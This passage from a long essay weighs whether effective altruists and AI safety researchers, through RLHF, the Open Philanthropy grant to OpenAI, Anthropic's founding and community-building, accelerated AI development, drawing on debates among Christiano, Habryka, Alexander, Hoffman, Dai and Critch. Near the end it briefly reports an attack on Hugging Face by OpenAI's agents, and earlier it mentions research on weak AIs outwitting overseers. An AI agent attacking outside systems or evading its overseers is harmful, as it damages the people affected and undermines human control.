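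He also argued that holding the method back would mostly have delayed a jump in AI progress. Language models would still have improved, but most people wouldn't have noticed until somebody made them pleasant to use. Investors would then have realised how far behind they were and spent heavily, and AI would have advanced more abruptly. Christiano thinks most of the effective safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. A sudden rush would shorten that period, and he thought this would cancel most of the benefit of the earlier delay.

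ChatGPT is some evidence that such gaps exist. Christiano thought it impressed people so much because they hadn't realised how much language models had improved since GPT-3. But his argument assumes that once people notice, nothing will restrain them. A commenter asked whether it would be better to avoid the gap and also decide not to rush. If governments or companies would use the delay to prepare some restraint, it is worth more than Christiano allows.

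Christiano argued that work on RLHF was useful because fields make progress by solving real problems one at a time, and because researchers won't take an exotic failure of RLHF seriously if nobody has built a system that uses it. He said building one also shows which predicted failures happen and teaches people how to turn an alignment proposal into something that works. He thinks Yudkowsky dismisses many plans as too complicated without having tried to make complicated things work.

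Christiano conceded in the comments that some of these benefits had arrived late. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF had not worked well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with a much smaller model, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale, which he called the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact.

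### What ChatGPT was worth

The longest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who takes a harsh view of the movement's overall record. He thought the success of ChatGPT should count as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and that most of that success was due to RLHF, the only substantial difference he could see between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also said that one and a half years had passed between the two without anyone else using RLHF. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

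Habryka recalled warning people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. They answered that RLHF wouldn't have much commercial effect, because if it did, people who cared about profit would already have been working on it. He thought Christiano had said the same, but said he might be misremembering.

Christiano first objected that if every important event in AI were credited with an effect this large, the total would far exceed the real variation in investment. He then withdrew part of the objection because independent ups and downs partly cancel. A hundred separate events could each shift investment by $10 billion and still produce a typical variation of only $100 billion. He was happy to accept Habryka's figure after learning that Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the figure an increase of 2 to 5%.

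They still disagreed about what the money did. Habryka thought a good part of it would go to work aimed much more directly at AGI than most AI investment is. He therefore guessed that the average dollar of it would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as an ordinary dollar spent on AI. He also thought ChatGPT might have made a huge difference to race dynamics. In the table, each lost year adds 1 point of existential risk, as in the invented cases earlier.

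| Estimate by | What he was judging | AI comes sooner by | Risk added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | a few days | about 0.01 |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 0.15 to 0.31 |

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which makes it responsible for at least four to eight weeks, many times Christiano's estimate of a few days. But even Habryka's highest figure for ChatGPT is well under six months, which a defender of the OpenAI grant gave as his lowest guess for the combined effect of everyone with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI.

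Neither man measured anything, and the total was open to dispute. Another commenter doubted that the big companies together could spend more than about $50 billion on AI in 2023. If that limit was right, either ChatGPT increased their spending by up to a fifth or Habryka's $10 billion figure was too high.

Habryka worried even more about the number of companies. He thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the leading AI labs had been, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI once both had committed to it. Someone replied that giant companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and that a public frightened by ChatGPT would be more willing to support regulation.

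### Whether imitation would have done as well

Christiano believed OpenAI could have made an equally successful chatbot with supervised fine-tuning. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, whereas earlier models had been tools for developers. If he was right, RLHF added little to the race, whatever effect ChatGPT had on it.

Two of OpenAI's earlier models offer a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest. For text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, it also used a reward model and reinforcement learning. In comparisons Christiano had seen, the newer model was only modestly better. One user, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, had noticed a bigger improvement between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had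 found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

Even a good comparison of these two models would understate what the research contributed, because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings. One participant in the discussion argued that its training already counted as a kind of reinforcement learning. The comparison tests only what OpenAI gained from the reward model and the last stage of training, not how good its chatbot would have been if nobody there had spent years on human feedback.

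In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, in its search engine Bing. It threatened and insulted some users. Habryka thought Sydney was the experiment he needed. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If that was right, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced something nobody could sell. He offered to bet that more supervised training without RLHF would still leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

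Others replied that Microsoft had done the training badly, pointing out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent terrible ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how bad its worst answers are. This would explain why the ordinary comparisons showed little difference and Sydney showed a large one. The guess also supports Habryka's side, because a company afraid to release its chatbot can't start a race with it.

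They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano said that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might have dropped the work if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. He didn't count Anthropic's RLHF team either, because many of its members came from OpenAI, and he wanted an example from a lab with no connection to Christiano. If the only likely replacements were other researchers worried about safety, policy-level reasoning greatly weakens the excuse that someone else would have done it.

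### If somebody else would have invented it

One commenter argued that if people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, the research did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that most scientific contributions consist of doing something sooner or better, so an inevitable discovery can still be worth making early. He added that if RLHF wasn't inevitable, its harm still has to be compared with its benefits.

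He was right on both points, and his reply also limits what he can claim from inevitability. Suppose safety researchers brought RLHF forward by L years. Each year of having it early removes s points of risk through better safety research, but also brings powerful AI forward by k years, each of which adds H points. Then

net effect = L × (s − kH)

If s is 0.1, k is 0.05 and H is 1, having the method two years early lowers risk by 0.1 points, and having it three months early lowers it by about 0.01. If k is 0.2, having it early raises risk in both cases. The more inevitable RLHF was, the smaller L is, but in this simple model L changes only the size of the effect. Whether the effect is good or bad depends on s, k and H, and Christiano and Habryka mostly disagree about k.

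The same commenter compared some of the research Christiano wanted to do next with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano thought most of this research carried no such risk, because a weak AI that outwits a weak overseer in a laboratory can't hurt anyone. But he accepted that the least worried people tend to choose the riskiest projects, and that outside oversight of such work was reasonable. OpenAI's early work on RLHF had no such oversight.

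### Alexander's list

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023) appeared in late November, soon after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and took him back. Alexander was answering critics who thought the movement had done nothing except fire Altman and support Sam Bankman-Fried. He listed the movement's accomplishments over about ten years, including roughly 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria. The first item under AI was the development of RLHF. In a footnote he explained that OpenAI's safety team had written the original paper and that at least two of its six authors, including Christiano, identified as effective altruists. He added that the first people to give feedback were volunteers Christiano had recruited from the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

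Alexander counted something as an achievement if effective altruists had paid for it or done the work. That test is enough to show that their malaria work was good, because nobody thinks preventing malaria deaths does harm on balance, and he also estimated how many deaths the donations had prevented. For RLHF, the test shows only that effective altruists were responsible, not that the result was good. A critic could copy the entry word for word into a list of the movement's worst mistakes, arguing that effective altruists developed the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT, which set Google and Microsoft racing and drew billions of dollars into AI.

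Christiano defended RLHF because he thought it had pushed people towards a cleaner and more flexible method than the crude ones they would otherwise have used. If a popular chatbot was coming at about the same time anyway, effective altruists can take credit for how companies train their models while accepting little blame for the AI race. But then they can't also take credit for ChatGPT's success, and Alexander would have to change his description of RLHF.

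Other items on the list have the same problem. Alexander included the founding of Anthropic, which he said was widely considered the only group with technology comparable to OpenAI's. Whether that was an achievement or a harm depends on whether the world needed a careful lab at the front or fewer labs there. He also listed OpenAI's promise to give a fifth of its resources to alignment. Six months after he published the list, OpenAI disbanded its alignment team.

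The forecaster Eli Lifland commented on the EA Forum copy of Alexander's essay that effective altruism had done some very good things, but that the essay didn't convincingly show it had been good for the world on balance. Surveys suggested that most of the movement's highly engaged members considered global catastrophes the most important problem, and AI was the most common choice. If they are right, a mistake about AI could outweigh everything the movement has done against malaria. Lifland later noted that Alexander had admitted a mistake, which addressed some of his criticism. Another commenter objected that the title implied success by the movement's own standards, and that people who cared most about the long-term future were sharing the essay without a caveat.

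### The fossil fuel community

Alexander had worried about the same ambiguity a year earlier. He opened his August 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022) by imagining that oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community", where Exxon and Greenpeace would go to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored with protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked this way. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, although many safety people thought the best hope was to delay superintelligent AI until somebody knew how to align it.

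Alexander considered whether people concerned about AI safety should treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies, by being less friendly to people who work on capabilities and by campaigning for regulation. AI Impacts, a research group, summarised and answered his objections in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. His main worry was an arms race in which campaigners mostly slowed down the United States and less careful people elsewhere built the technology first. He also worried that pushing for slower progress would betray the AI researchers with whom safety people had been cooperating. AI Impacts replied that fear of the researchers' anger was a fair reason for caution, but that calling the push a betrayal gave it a moral meaning it didn't deserve.

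Staying friendly with the labs had a drawback that Alexander only hints at in his comparison. *What just happened?* is a later history of how work done in the name of alignment came to boost capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Its writer had once voted down a post on this subject, probably out of fear that the safety community would alienate OpenAI, and was horrified to rediscover it. If many people behaved like this, friendship with the labs made it less likely that anyone would notice when safety research was helping the race. Habryka similarly complained that people had dismissed his warnings about RLHF, though he was describing honest disagreement rather than fear.

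*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a response to the essay, called for the AI equivalent of environmentalists who develop alternative energy, people who would work directly on curing diseases or producing cheap energy without assuming that somebody has to build AGI first. The mood became harsher after ChatGPT. When Akash shared one of Alexander's later essays on the EA Forum in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one commenter said that the AI safety community had created the AGI race. Another suggested that effective altruists give up their close ties to the industry and treat the AI companies themselves as the danger.

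### Alexander in 2026

Alexander's view changed in the opposite direction. In 2026 Rob Bensinger of MIRI complained on X that effective altruists had been a major early source of money and staff for two of the leading AI companies. He gave only about a 55% chance that their effect on AI risk had been positive. Alexander replied that if people like Bensinger had gotten their way, nobody would have founded Anthropic and no safety-minded people would have joined the labs. The race would now be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, he said, whose alignment teams would do little more than stop models from saying bad things.

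Alexander accepted that the world would have gained "a couple more years" in exchange. This estimate of acceleration is far larger than Christiano's or Habryka's because it covers everything the movement did for the labs, not only RLHF. But Alexander thought the extra years would have been worthless, because what matters is the time between people waking up to the danger and the danger arriving. Without the labs, he argued, both would have come later by the same amount.

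Alexander's argument resembles Christiano's argument about the jump, but Christiano claimed only that a later rush would cancel most of the benefit of delay, while Alexander claimed that the benefit was zero. Some preparation depends on time rather than public alarm, since researchers can train students and governments can build institutions before most people are worried. If even a tenth of the useful preparation works like this, two extra years would have given the world the equivalent of about ten more weeks to prepare.

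In the same reply, Alexander also blamed MIRI for "all of our current problems", because it had introduced DeepMind to its funders and got Altman and Musk interested in AI. If a couple of years make no difference, it is hard to see why getting the two men interested early did so much harm. He could answer that MIRI's mistake was to attract the wrong people, since he complained that it had told some of the worst people in the world how powerful AI would be. But then the same criticism applies to the safety-minded researchers who improved OpenAI's products, because they also strengthened a company that he now distrusts.

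Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought Alexander was quite unfair to MIRI and disagreed with much of his account of what had gone well. Alexander had counted Ilya Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, as a gain, and Shlegeris asked why Alexander believed it was working on alignment at all. Alexander answered that he had no inside knowledge, but that Sutskever seemed genuinely frightened of AI and had shown courage in trying to remove Altman. Another commenter pointed out that the company had published nothing about how it planned to make progress on alignment. Alexander also withdrew his claim that MIRI had a deliberate strategy of undermining effective altruists.

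## Wei Dai, Oliver Habryka and Ben Hoffman on whether the movement itself did harm

Ben Hoffman, Wei Dai and Oliver Habryka, who come from the rationalist community or its edges, criticise choices that both halves of the movement made, whereas Alexander and Bensinger were arguing about which half had done the damage. Hoffman's criticism is the easiest to check because he published it in April 2017, within weeks of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and more than five years before ChatGPT.

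### What Hoffman predicted

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that good people had tried to fund safer AI and had instead funded "the thing most likely to make that exact problem worse". He had once shared a house with Paul Christiano and admired his work, but he reported that nobody he had asked in the field would claim, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as its founders conceived it was a good idea.

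He considered two possibilities. If OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, DeepMind would lose its comfortable lead, and with it the time to stop and check dangerous work. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also create more rivals, some of whom might not care about safety. If the research didn't lead towards superintelligence, OpenAI would draw money, attention and recruits away from groups such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on the long-run problem.

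Hoffman thought the research probably didn't lead there. That now looks like a mistake, but he was largely right about what would follow if it did. By Jaan Tallinn's account, OpenAI's arrival ruined Demis Hassabis's plan to use DeepMind's lead to work on safety. Hoffman described this mechanism in 2017 without knowing about the plan.

His readers objected that many labs were already in the race. One pointed out that Google Brain and the AI labs at Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all older than OpenAI. Hoffman admitted that he might have overrated DeepMind because Hassabis was good at self-promotion. Another reader, Andrew Schreiber, thought that DeepMind had done far more than OpenAI to start an arms race. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, which people in East Asia have played for thousands of years, and Schreiber expected governments there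 to respond with supercomputers. These are good reasons to doubt that DeepMind's lead was safe, but OpenAI, rather than any of the labs on the first reader's list, released the chatbot that set off the rush of 2023.

Hoffman's prediction about openness was half right. One reader told him that safety-minded staff had already made the "Open" in OpenAI's name meaningless. Hoffman answered that outsiders should go by a company's public promises, since hints from insiders are weak evidence compared with its incentives. The reader was right about the models, which OpenAI soon began to withhold, but OpenAI still published the scaling laws.

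He was wrong to suspect that OpenAI would make it harder for long-run safety organisations to raise funds. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy considerably increased its giving to the field from about 2016. His related worry about recruits has held up better. He expected that people who had just discovered AI safety would find a capabilities lab at the centre of it, and within a few years 80,000 Hours was sending safety-minded engineers to the labs.

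### Buying a seat, and trust without results

In a second essay, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) discussed the price of Karnofsky's seat on the board. Some people thought $30 million was cheap, since it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced. Hoffman thought the low price meant that OpenAI wanted something other than money, namely the approval of the main funder of AI safety.

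Hoffman's arithmetic relied on the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, most of which never arrived. A reader warned him at the time that the money had only been pledged, and a LessWrong commenter cited an estimate that OpenAI cost only about $9 million a year to run. Hoffman answered that if $30 million was a lot of money to OpenAI, then Open Philanthropy had substantially scaled up an organisation that made AI more dangerous.

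Hoffman thought the grant to OpenAI did harm whether or not the lab needed the money. Dustin Moskovitz concluded that the grant had not sped anything up, because OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. The two men disagree about how much an endorsement matters. One of Hoffman's readers, a friend of someone closely involved in the deal, saw no sign that OpenAI needed help with its reputation, because it had famous founders and was hiring everyone it wanted. Another reader said she knew of nobody who had taken the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety.

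Hoffman replied that he was worried about people who would arrive a year later, see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants, and take this as an endorsement. If the other groups that Open Philanthropy funded also kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, he thought newcomers would believe there was a consensus. This is plausible, and many safety-minded people did go to work at OpenAI. But Christiano and Dario Amodei were already there, and their presence might have persuaded recruits even without the grant.

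Hoffman makes his most general criticism in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which recommends charities and earned its reputation by asking how much good each dollar does. Yet GiveWell measured its own success by how much money people gave on its advice. It once estimated that VillageReach, a charity that helped deliver vaccines in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000, and later came to doubt the estimate. Hoffman found that GiveWell still counted the money it had sent to VillageReach as part of its impact.

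He argued that the same people relied on this reputation to move from choosing charities to designing programmes, and then to buying a say in an organisation for which they had no specific plan. At each step, he said, they asked for more trust before anyone had checked the results of the previous one. He compared this to a friend's three-year-old, who was supposed to earn stickers on a chart by behaving well, but one morning covered the chart with stickers herself.

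Hoffman agreed with Open Philanthropy that openness was dangerous, accepted that insiders might know things he didn't, and wasn't sure that the grant was bad. He thought that joining "the bad guys" to restrain them must often be a mistake, but he cited Oskar Schindler, who joined the Nazi party and saved about 1,200 Jews. He advised outsiders to wait for results before trusting Open Philanthropy with more.

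This criticism has held up better than his forecasts because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI later did. Seven years later, people were still arguing over the grant, with no outside review to settle the matter. But a funder whom nobody checks may still make good decisions, so the essay supports auditing the grant but doesn't show that the grant did harm.

### Dai turns down Anthropic

Anthropic invited Dai to invest in its first funding round. He declined, and explained why in a LessWrong comment in 2025, when the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. He remembered the original valuation as $1 billion, higher than press estimates.

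Dai didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he expected Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He noticed that the company had invited a number of rationalists and effective altruists, and suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He had also considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted investors who would hold it to account. But as he recalled, small investors would have put their money into a separate company that held the shares, and its manager, who wasn't known for worrying about AI risk, would have cast all the votes. Anthropic told him that this was common among start-ups, and Dai accepted that, but he knew that some companies pass the votes on to the investors.

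Dai's doubts about the leaders went back to a private document by Amodei called "The Big Blob of Compute". A reader asked whether Dai could prove that he had refused because of the risk and not because he expected a poor return. Dai pointed to a comment he had written in 2023, and said he had thought before then that it was bad manners to discuss a private document. The comment doesn't prove what he was thinking in 2021, but he wrote it long before the company was worth hundreds of billions.

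Dai extended his judgment to the founders and early investors of AGI companies in general. He thinks they "made negative contributions to our civilizational trajectory by increasing x-risk". By implication, that includes Tallinn and Moskovitz. Dai was objecting to a proposal to let investors all over the world buy shares in AGI companies, because he thought it would legitimise a huge windfall for the founders and early investors. A defender of the proposal answered that these people had followed the rules of the time, and that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily.

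Another commenter thought Dai could have invested and said publicly that it wasn't an endorsement. His money would have been trivial next to everybody else's, so withholding it hadn't hurt the founders. Someone replied that early investors are much harder to replace than later ones, and that most of Anthropic's early staff had joined because safety people seemed to approve. An investor who criticises a company may also be shut out of later rounds, and will lose money if he campaigns for rules that hurt it.

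The point about approval has some support. In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, Remmelt Ellen describes how prominent people in the safety community told engineers to apply to Anthropic while wealthy allies invested. Tallinn thinks such approval plausibly helped with hiring. The point about silence is weaker, since Tallinn has criticised Anthropic in public while holding its shares.

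Even so, approval of Anthropic does harm only if the company itself does harm. Someone who agrees with Joe Carlsmith that the industry would be worse without Anthropic could accept everything Dai says about signalling and still think the signal is good. Dai's refusal therefore depends mostly on his low opinion of the leaders' caution, which he based on a document that few people had seen.

### Why Dai doesn't regret the money

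Dai could have made a fortune by investing in Anthropic and given it away, as Tallinn hopes to do. When a reader asked whether he regretted missing a return of perhaps 350 times his money, he said no, partly because he finds it hard to identify people who won't do more harm than good with it. He had often regretted his past attempts to direct money to others, and thought their overall effect was unclear or even negative. He wrote that his giving would have to be "clearly net positive" to justify the investment.

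If a share p of the grants do good and the rest do an equal amount of harm, a 350-fold return does net good worth 350 × (2p − 1) times the original investment. At Karnofsky's odds of 51 to 49, that multiple is 7, so an investor who put in $1 million would do as much net good as someone who gave away $7 million with no risk of doing harm. If p is 50%, the investor does no net good, and if it is 49%, he does $7 million worth of net harm. Dai's position makes sense if he can't tell whether p is above or below half. Tallinn has also said that he often can't tell, but he needs to believe that p is above half.

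Dai connected this to strategy stealing, the idea in AI alignment that if an AI with bad goals finds a good way to gain power, people with good goals can copy the method and keep their share. He had watched other people gain money and influence by a method he thought wrong, and asked how he was supposed to copy it. If the more scrupulous half of a movement refuses such opportunities, the other half will end up with most of its money. Dai's account of his decision doesn't resolve this problem.

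### The plan to win the race

Dai's criticism of the movement goes back further than the labs. In a comment on *What just happened?*, he pointed out that MIRI had spent years planning to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded that attempt.

Hoffman wrote that he had no good plan for working directly on AI risk and didn't think anyone else did, which is a problem for people who think the money should have gone to MIRI.

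Dai argues against the plan to race to build Friendly AI in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, where he worries about people who are good at philosophy but bad at strategy. In a comment on *The problem of graceful deference*, a post about when to rely on other people's judgment, he listed some of what he sees as Yudkowsky's errors. He wrote that Yudkowsky had aimed for a "technological victory" without worrying enough that this would inspire others to try the same, and had thought that a small team could win the race while also having to make its AI safe. Dai says he thought at the time that MIRI should campaign for a pause instead.

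On this view, the labs took from MIRI both its warning and the idea that the right people should build advanced AI first. Altman proposed the same thing to Musk in 2015, with Google as the rival. The resemblance is striking, but ambitious people can easily decide that they are the right ones to build something without a philosopher's influence.

A commenter who described his reply as a quarter devil's advocacy argued that Dai had conflated Yudkowsky's decision to try to build a friendly superintelligence with his decision to tell people loudly how important superintelligence would be. In Dai's account, as the commenter summarised it, Shane Legg got the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 and co-founded DeepMind ten years later. A talk that only warned people might have had the same effect on him. If so, abandoning MIRI's plan to build the AI would not have prevented DeepMind, and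 the harm came from the publicity.

Dai is not satisfied with MIRI's new strategy of campaigning to stop AI either. He thinks MIRI focuses too much on misalignment and is too confident about it. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, he argues, the public may stop listening while other dangers remain. His doubts about both the old and new strategies are consistent with his view that well-meaning people often make things worse, but they leave very few people he would fund.

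### Why Habryka carried on

Habryka was among those who warned that RLHF would help companies sell AI. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong, and until 2023 it also ran shared offices in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. He and his colleague Ben Pace closed the offices partly because they had come to doubt that helping this community grow made the world safer. One LessWrong reader welcomed the closure but thought the effect of the community's growth was "positive and massive". He argued that experiments on real models were very valuable for alignment, and that things usually turn out less bad than people fear.

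The offices were an example of what funders call capacity-building: recruiting, training and connecting people who might work on a problem. In a later discussion, one participant argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of such work, it has probably been strongly net negative so far. Another participant disagreed, for reasons she described as close to Habryka's. She argued that anyone who blames capacity-building for the labs should also credit it for the movement trying to prevent a catastrophe, and she thought the world would be worse without that movement.

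Habryka's verdict is therefore less sweeping than his complaints about RLHF suggest. If each lost year again adds 1 point of risk, the whole movement would have to reduce risk by about 0.3 points to offset his highest estimate of ChatGPT's effect. That would be hard but not hopeless, though the figure leaves out the founding of the labs.

Another participant in the discussion argued that there is reason to continue even if the overall record is poor, because some kinds of capacity-building undermine what other kinds achieve, and it is possible to predict which ones will with "reasonably-high confidence". Suppose a funder backs five projects that each do 10 units of good and five that each do 9 units of harm. The total is 5 units of good, but if the funder can identify the harmful projects in advance and drop them, the total is 50. Lightcone's choices fit this reasoning, since it closed the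 offices and kept LessWrong running.

The prediction is the weak point, because the people who paid for OpenAI's board seat and worked on RLHF also thought they could tell good projects from bad ones. Some of the harm may come from habits that affect every project, and a funder couldn't fix those by dropping half the projects. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes the worry that a larger, more professional and more mainstream movement loses its integrity and its ability to think clearly, and it associates some of its worries with Habryka.

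### Critch's case for OpenAI

In May 2023, when many people in the movement were angry at OpenAI, Andrew Critch defended it. Critch had worked at MIRI and helped to found the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he praised OpenAI's products for making the public debate concrete. He defended the company even though he gave humanity only about a 20% chance of surviving the next fifty years.

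Critch thought that OpenAI was attacked more than other labs because it told the public more, which gave critics more to attack. He thought other companies would learn to say less, leaving the world less aware of the danger. He had seen something similar happen to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. As Critch remembered it, many safety advocates were rude to LeCun between about 2015 and 2020, and LeCun's public comments on AI risk then got much worse. Critch regretted not having spoken up.

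Critch directed his own anger at Microsoft, which he wanted regulators to bar from training large models because of its reckless releases. A commenter found this strange, since Microsoft could release those products only because OpenAI had partnered with it. Critch also said that OpenAI had behaved as its announcements had led him to expect. He said this in May 2023, and it became harder to defend a year later, when OpenAI disbanded its alignment team.

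The most detailed reply estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive because of OpenAI. Its writer reasoned that if the date depends only on the price of computing power, OpenAI has no effect on it, and the company does good by producing weaker systems that people can study first. If the date depends on new ideas and on somebody daring to try them, then OpenAI brought it forward by betting on GPT-3 and RLHF. He thought the real world was closer to the second case.

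Let L be how much sooner something like ChatGPT appeared because of OpenAI, and c the share of that gain that doesn't carry over to AGI because computing power sets the pace. The acceleration is then

T = L × (1 − c)

The writer guessed that L was 3 to 7 years. Another commenter thought that Google and others had been only about six months from releasing their own products. The values of c in the table are invented.

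| Head start from OpenAI (L) | AGI sooner, if c = 0.1 | If c = 0.5 | If c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.45 years | 0.25 years | 0.05 years |
| 3 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 7 years | 6.3 years | 3.5 years | 0.7 years |

The estimates run from less than three weeks to more than six years, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the guesses for L and c. The range for L is probably narrower than it looks, because the two commenters were measuring from different moments. The shorter estimate starts in late 2022, when Google was close to a product and GPT-3 had already shown everyone what to build. The longer one starts before GPT-3 and depends on who else would have tried.

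The writer still put OpenAI at about the 90th percentile of the companies that might have existed in its place, and credited it for its charter and for withholding the technical details of GPT-4. He gave it no credit for alerting the public, because he thought that almost any company with such a product would have sold it, and that OpenAI had helped cause the situation it was warning about. Another reader pointed out that the extra years would have been less useful than they sound. Before large language models, much writing on alignment assumed that an AGI would work like a conventional program, and researchers had little to experiment on.

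### Whether the warnings were worth it

Critch credited OpenAI's products with waking people up. In the autumn of 2026, the movement could also claim a large share of the credit. Zvi Mowshowitz collected signs of the change. Polls found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, and 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had convinced Representative Greg Casar of the danger. Nate Soares, its co-author, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington to meet one representative, about six came in to ask questions such as how much time was left.

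A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on rogue AI. Its witnesses included the president of METR, the head of the testing group Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. An observer reported that most of the senators understood terms such as misalignment, and that one asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself.

The hearing probably would not have happened without the movement, which had supplied much of the vocabulary and expertise. But lawmakers were paying attention largely because of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. One pollster found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in a single week as in the previous year. The movement had an explanation ready for these events, but it had also helped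 to build OpenAI and Anthropic.

Earlier in 2026, a sceptic on the EA Forum had questioned whether even the explanation was the movement's doing. He was responding to Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist who had criticised effective altruists in 2015 for their interest in AI and now admitted that he had been wrong. The sceptic accepted that the movement had been right about how fast AI would advance, but doubted that it had changed much. He wrote that people had already learned to fear intelligent machines from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, and that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings without the movement. He expected companies to study what happens inside their models whether or not anyone worried about extinction, because customers don't want a black box.

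Others answered by listing what effective altruists had built or staffed, including government AI security institutes, independent testers such as METR, and training programmes for researchers. A reader objected that these are only steps towards safety, and that the sceptic had asked whether the steps achieved anything. The argument from films is weaker than it looks, because Matthews had presumably seen *The Terminator* before 2015 and still dismissed the danger. A senator also can't learn from a frightening story what to test for or whom to call as a witness.

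The sceptic's argument also works against the movement's harsher critics. If AI would have developed in much the same way without effective altruists, then they didn't speed it up either, and the worst one can say is that they wasted money that could have bought malaria nets. One of the people who replied to him thought it was a stronger criticism that early safety efforts had made the race start sooner and run faster.

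henryaj, who joined the movement around 2013, makes that argument in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, an essay from the summer of 2026 that also begins with Matthews. The essay compares effective altruists to virologists who were right that viruses are dangerous and then made them more dangerous in the laboratory. henryaj blames the movement's members for RLHF and the scaling laws, without which, he thinks, nobody would have wanted to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

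His best evidence comes from Karen Hao's account of GPT-3. Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei insisted and other leaders supported him. Most claims that somebody else would have done the same thing are guesses about people who never had the chance, but these researchers had it and advised against it.

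henryaj also compares the movement to Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard first kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same, and pushed the American government to build the bomb only when he thought that Germany was building one. The people who warned about AI had no such evidence, the essay argues, because it isn't obvious that anyone else was spending millions on large language models. A Chinese lab has since released an open model that is, by the writer's account, nearly as good as one of Anthropic's best, so the race to stay ahead may have produced the rival that it was meant to beat.

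But Szilard could keep a secret because only a few physicists knew it. The idea that machines might become more intelligent than people was already public. As a student, some twenty years before he read *Superintelligence*, Musk had listed AI among the five things most likely to affect humanity's future. A commenter on the EA Forum argued that it was necessary to write for a small community, because if Yudkowsky had written nothing, there might be hardly any safety community, and disaster would come later but be more likely. The commenter thought the mistake was to promote the subject in a popular book that would reach careless entrepreneurs.

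The middle course would have been difficult to follow. Legg heard about AGI at a talk, and Hassabis met Peter Thiel at the rationalists' own conference, years before *Superintelligence* came out. The small community already included the entrepreneurs, but it had far fewer of the politicians and voters who could restrain the labs. Those groups began to pay close attention only in 2026, and even then, after the sharpest rise in interest so far, American voters ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.
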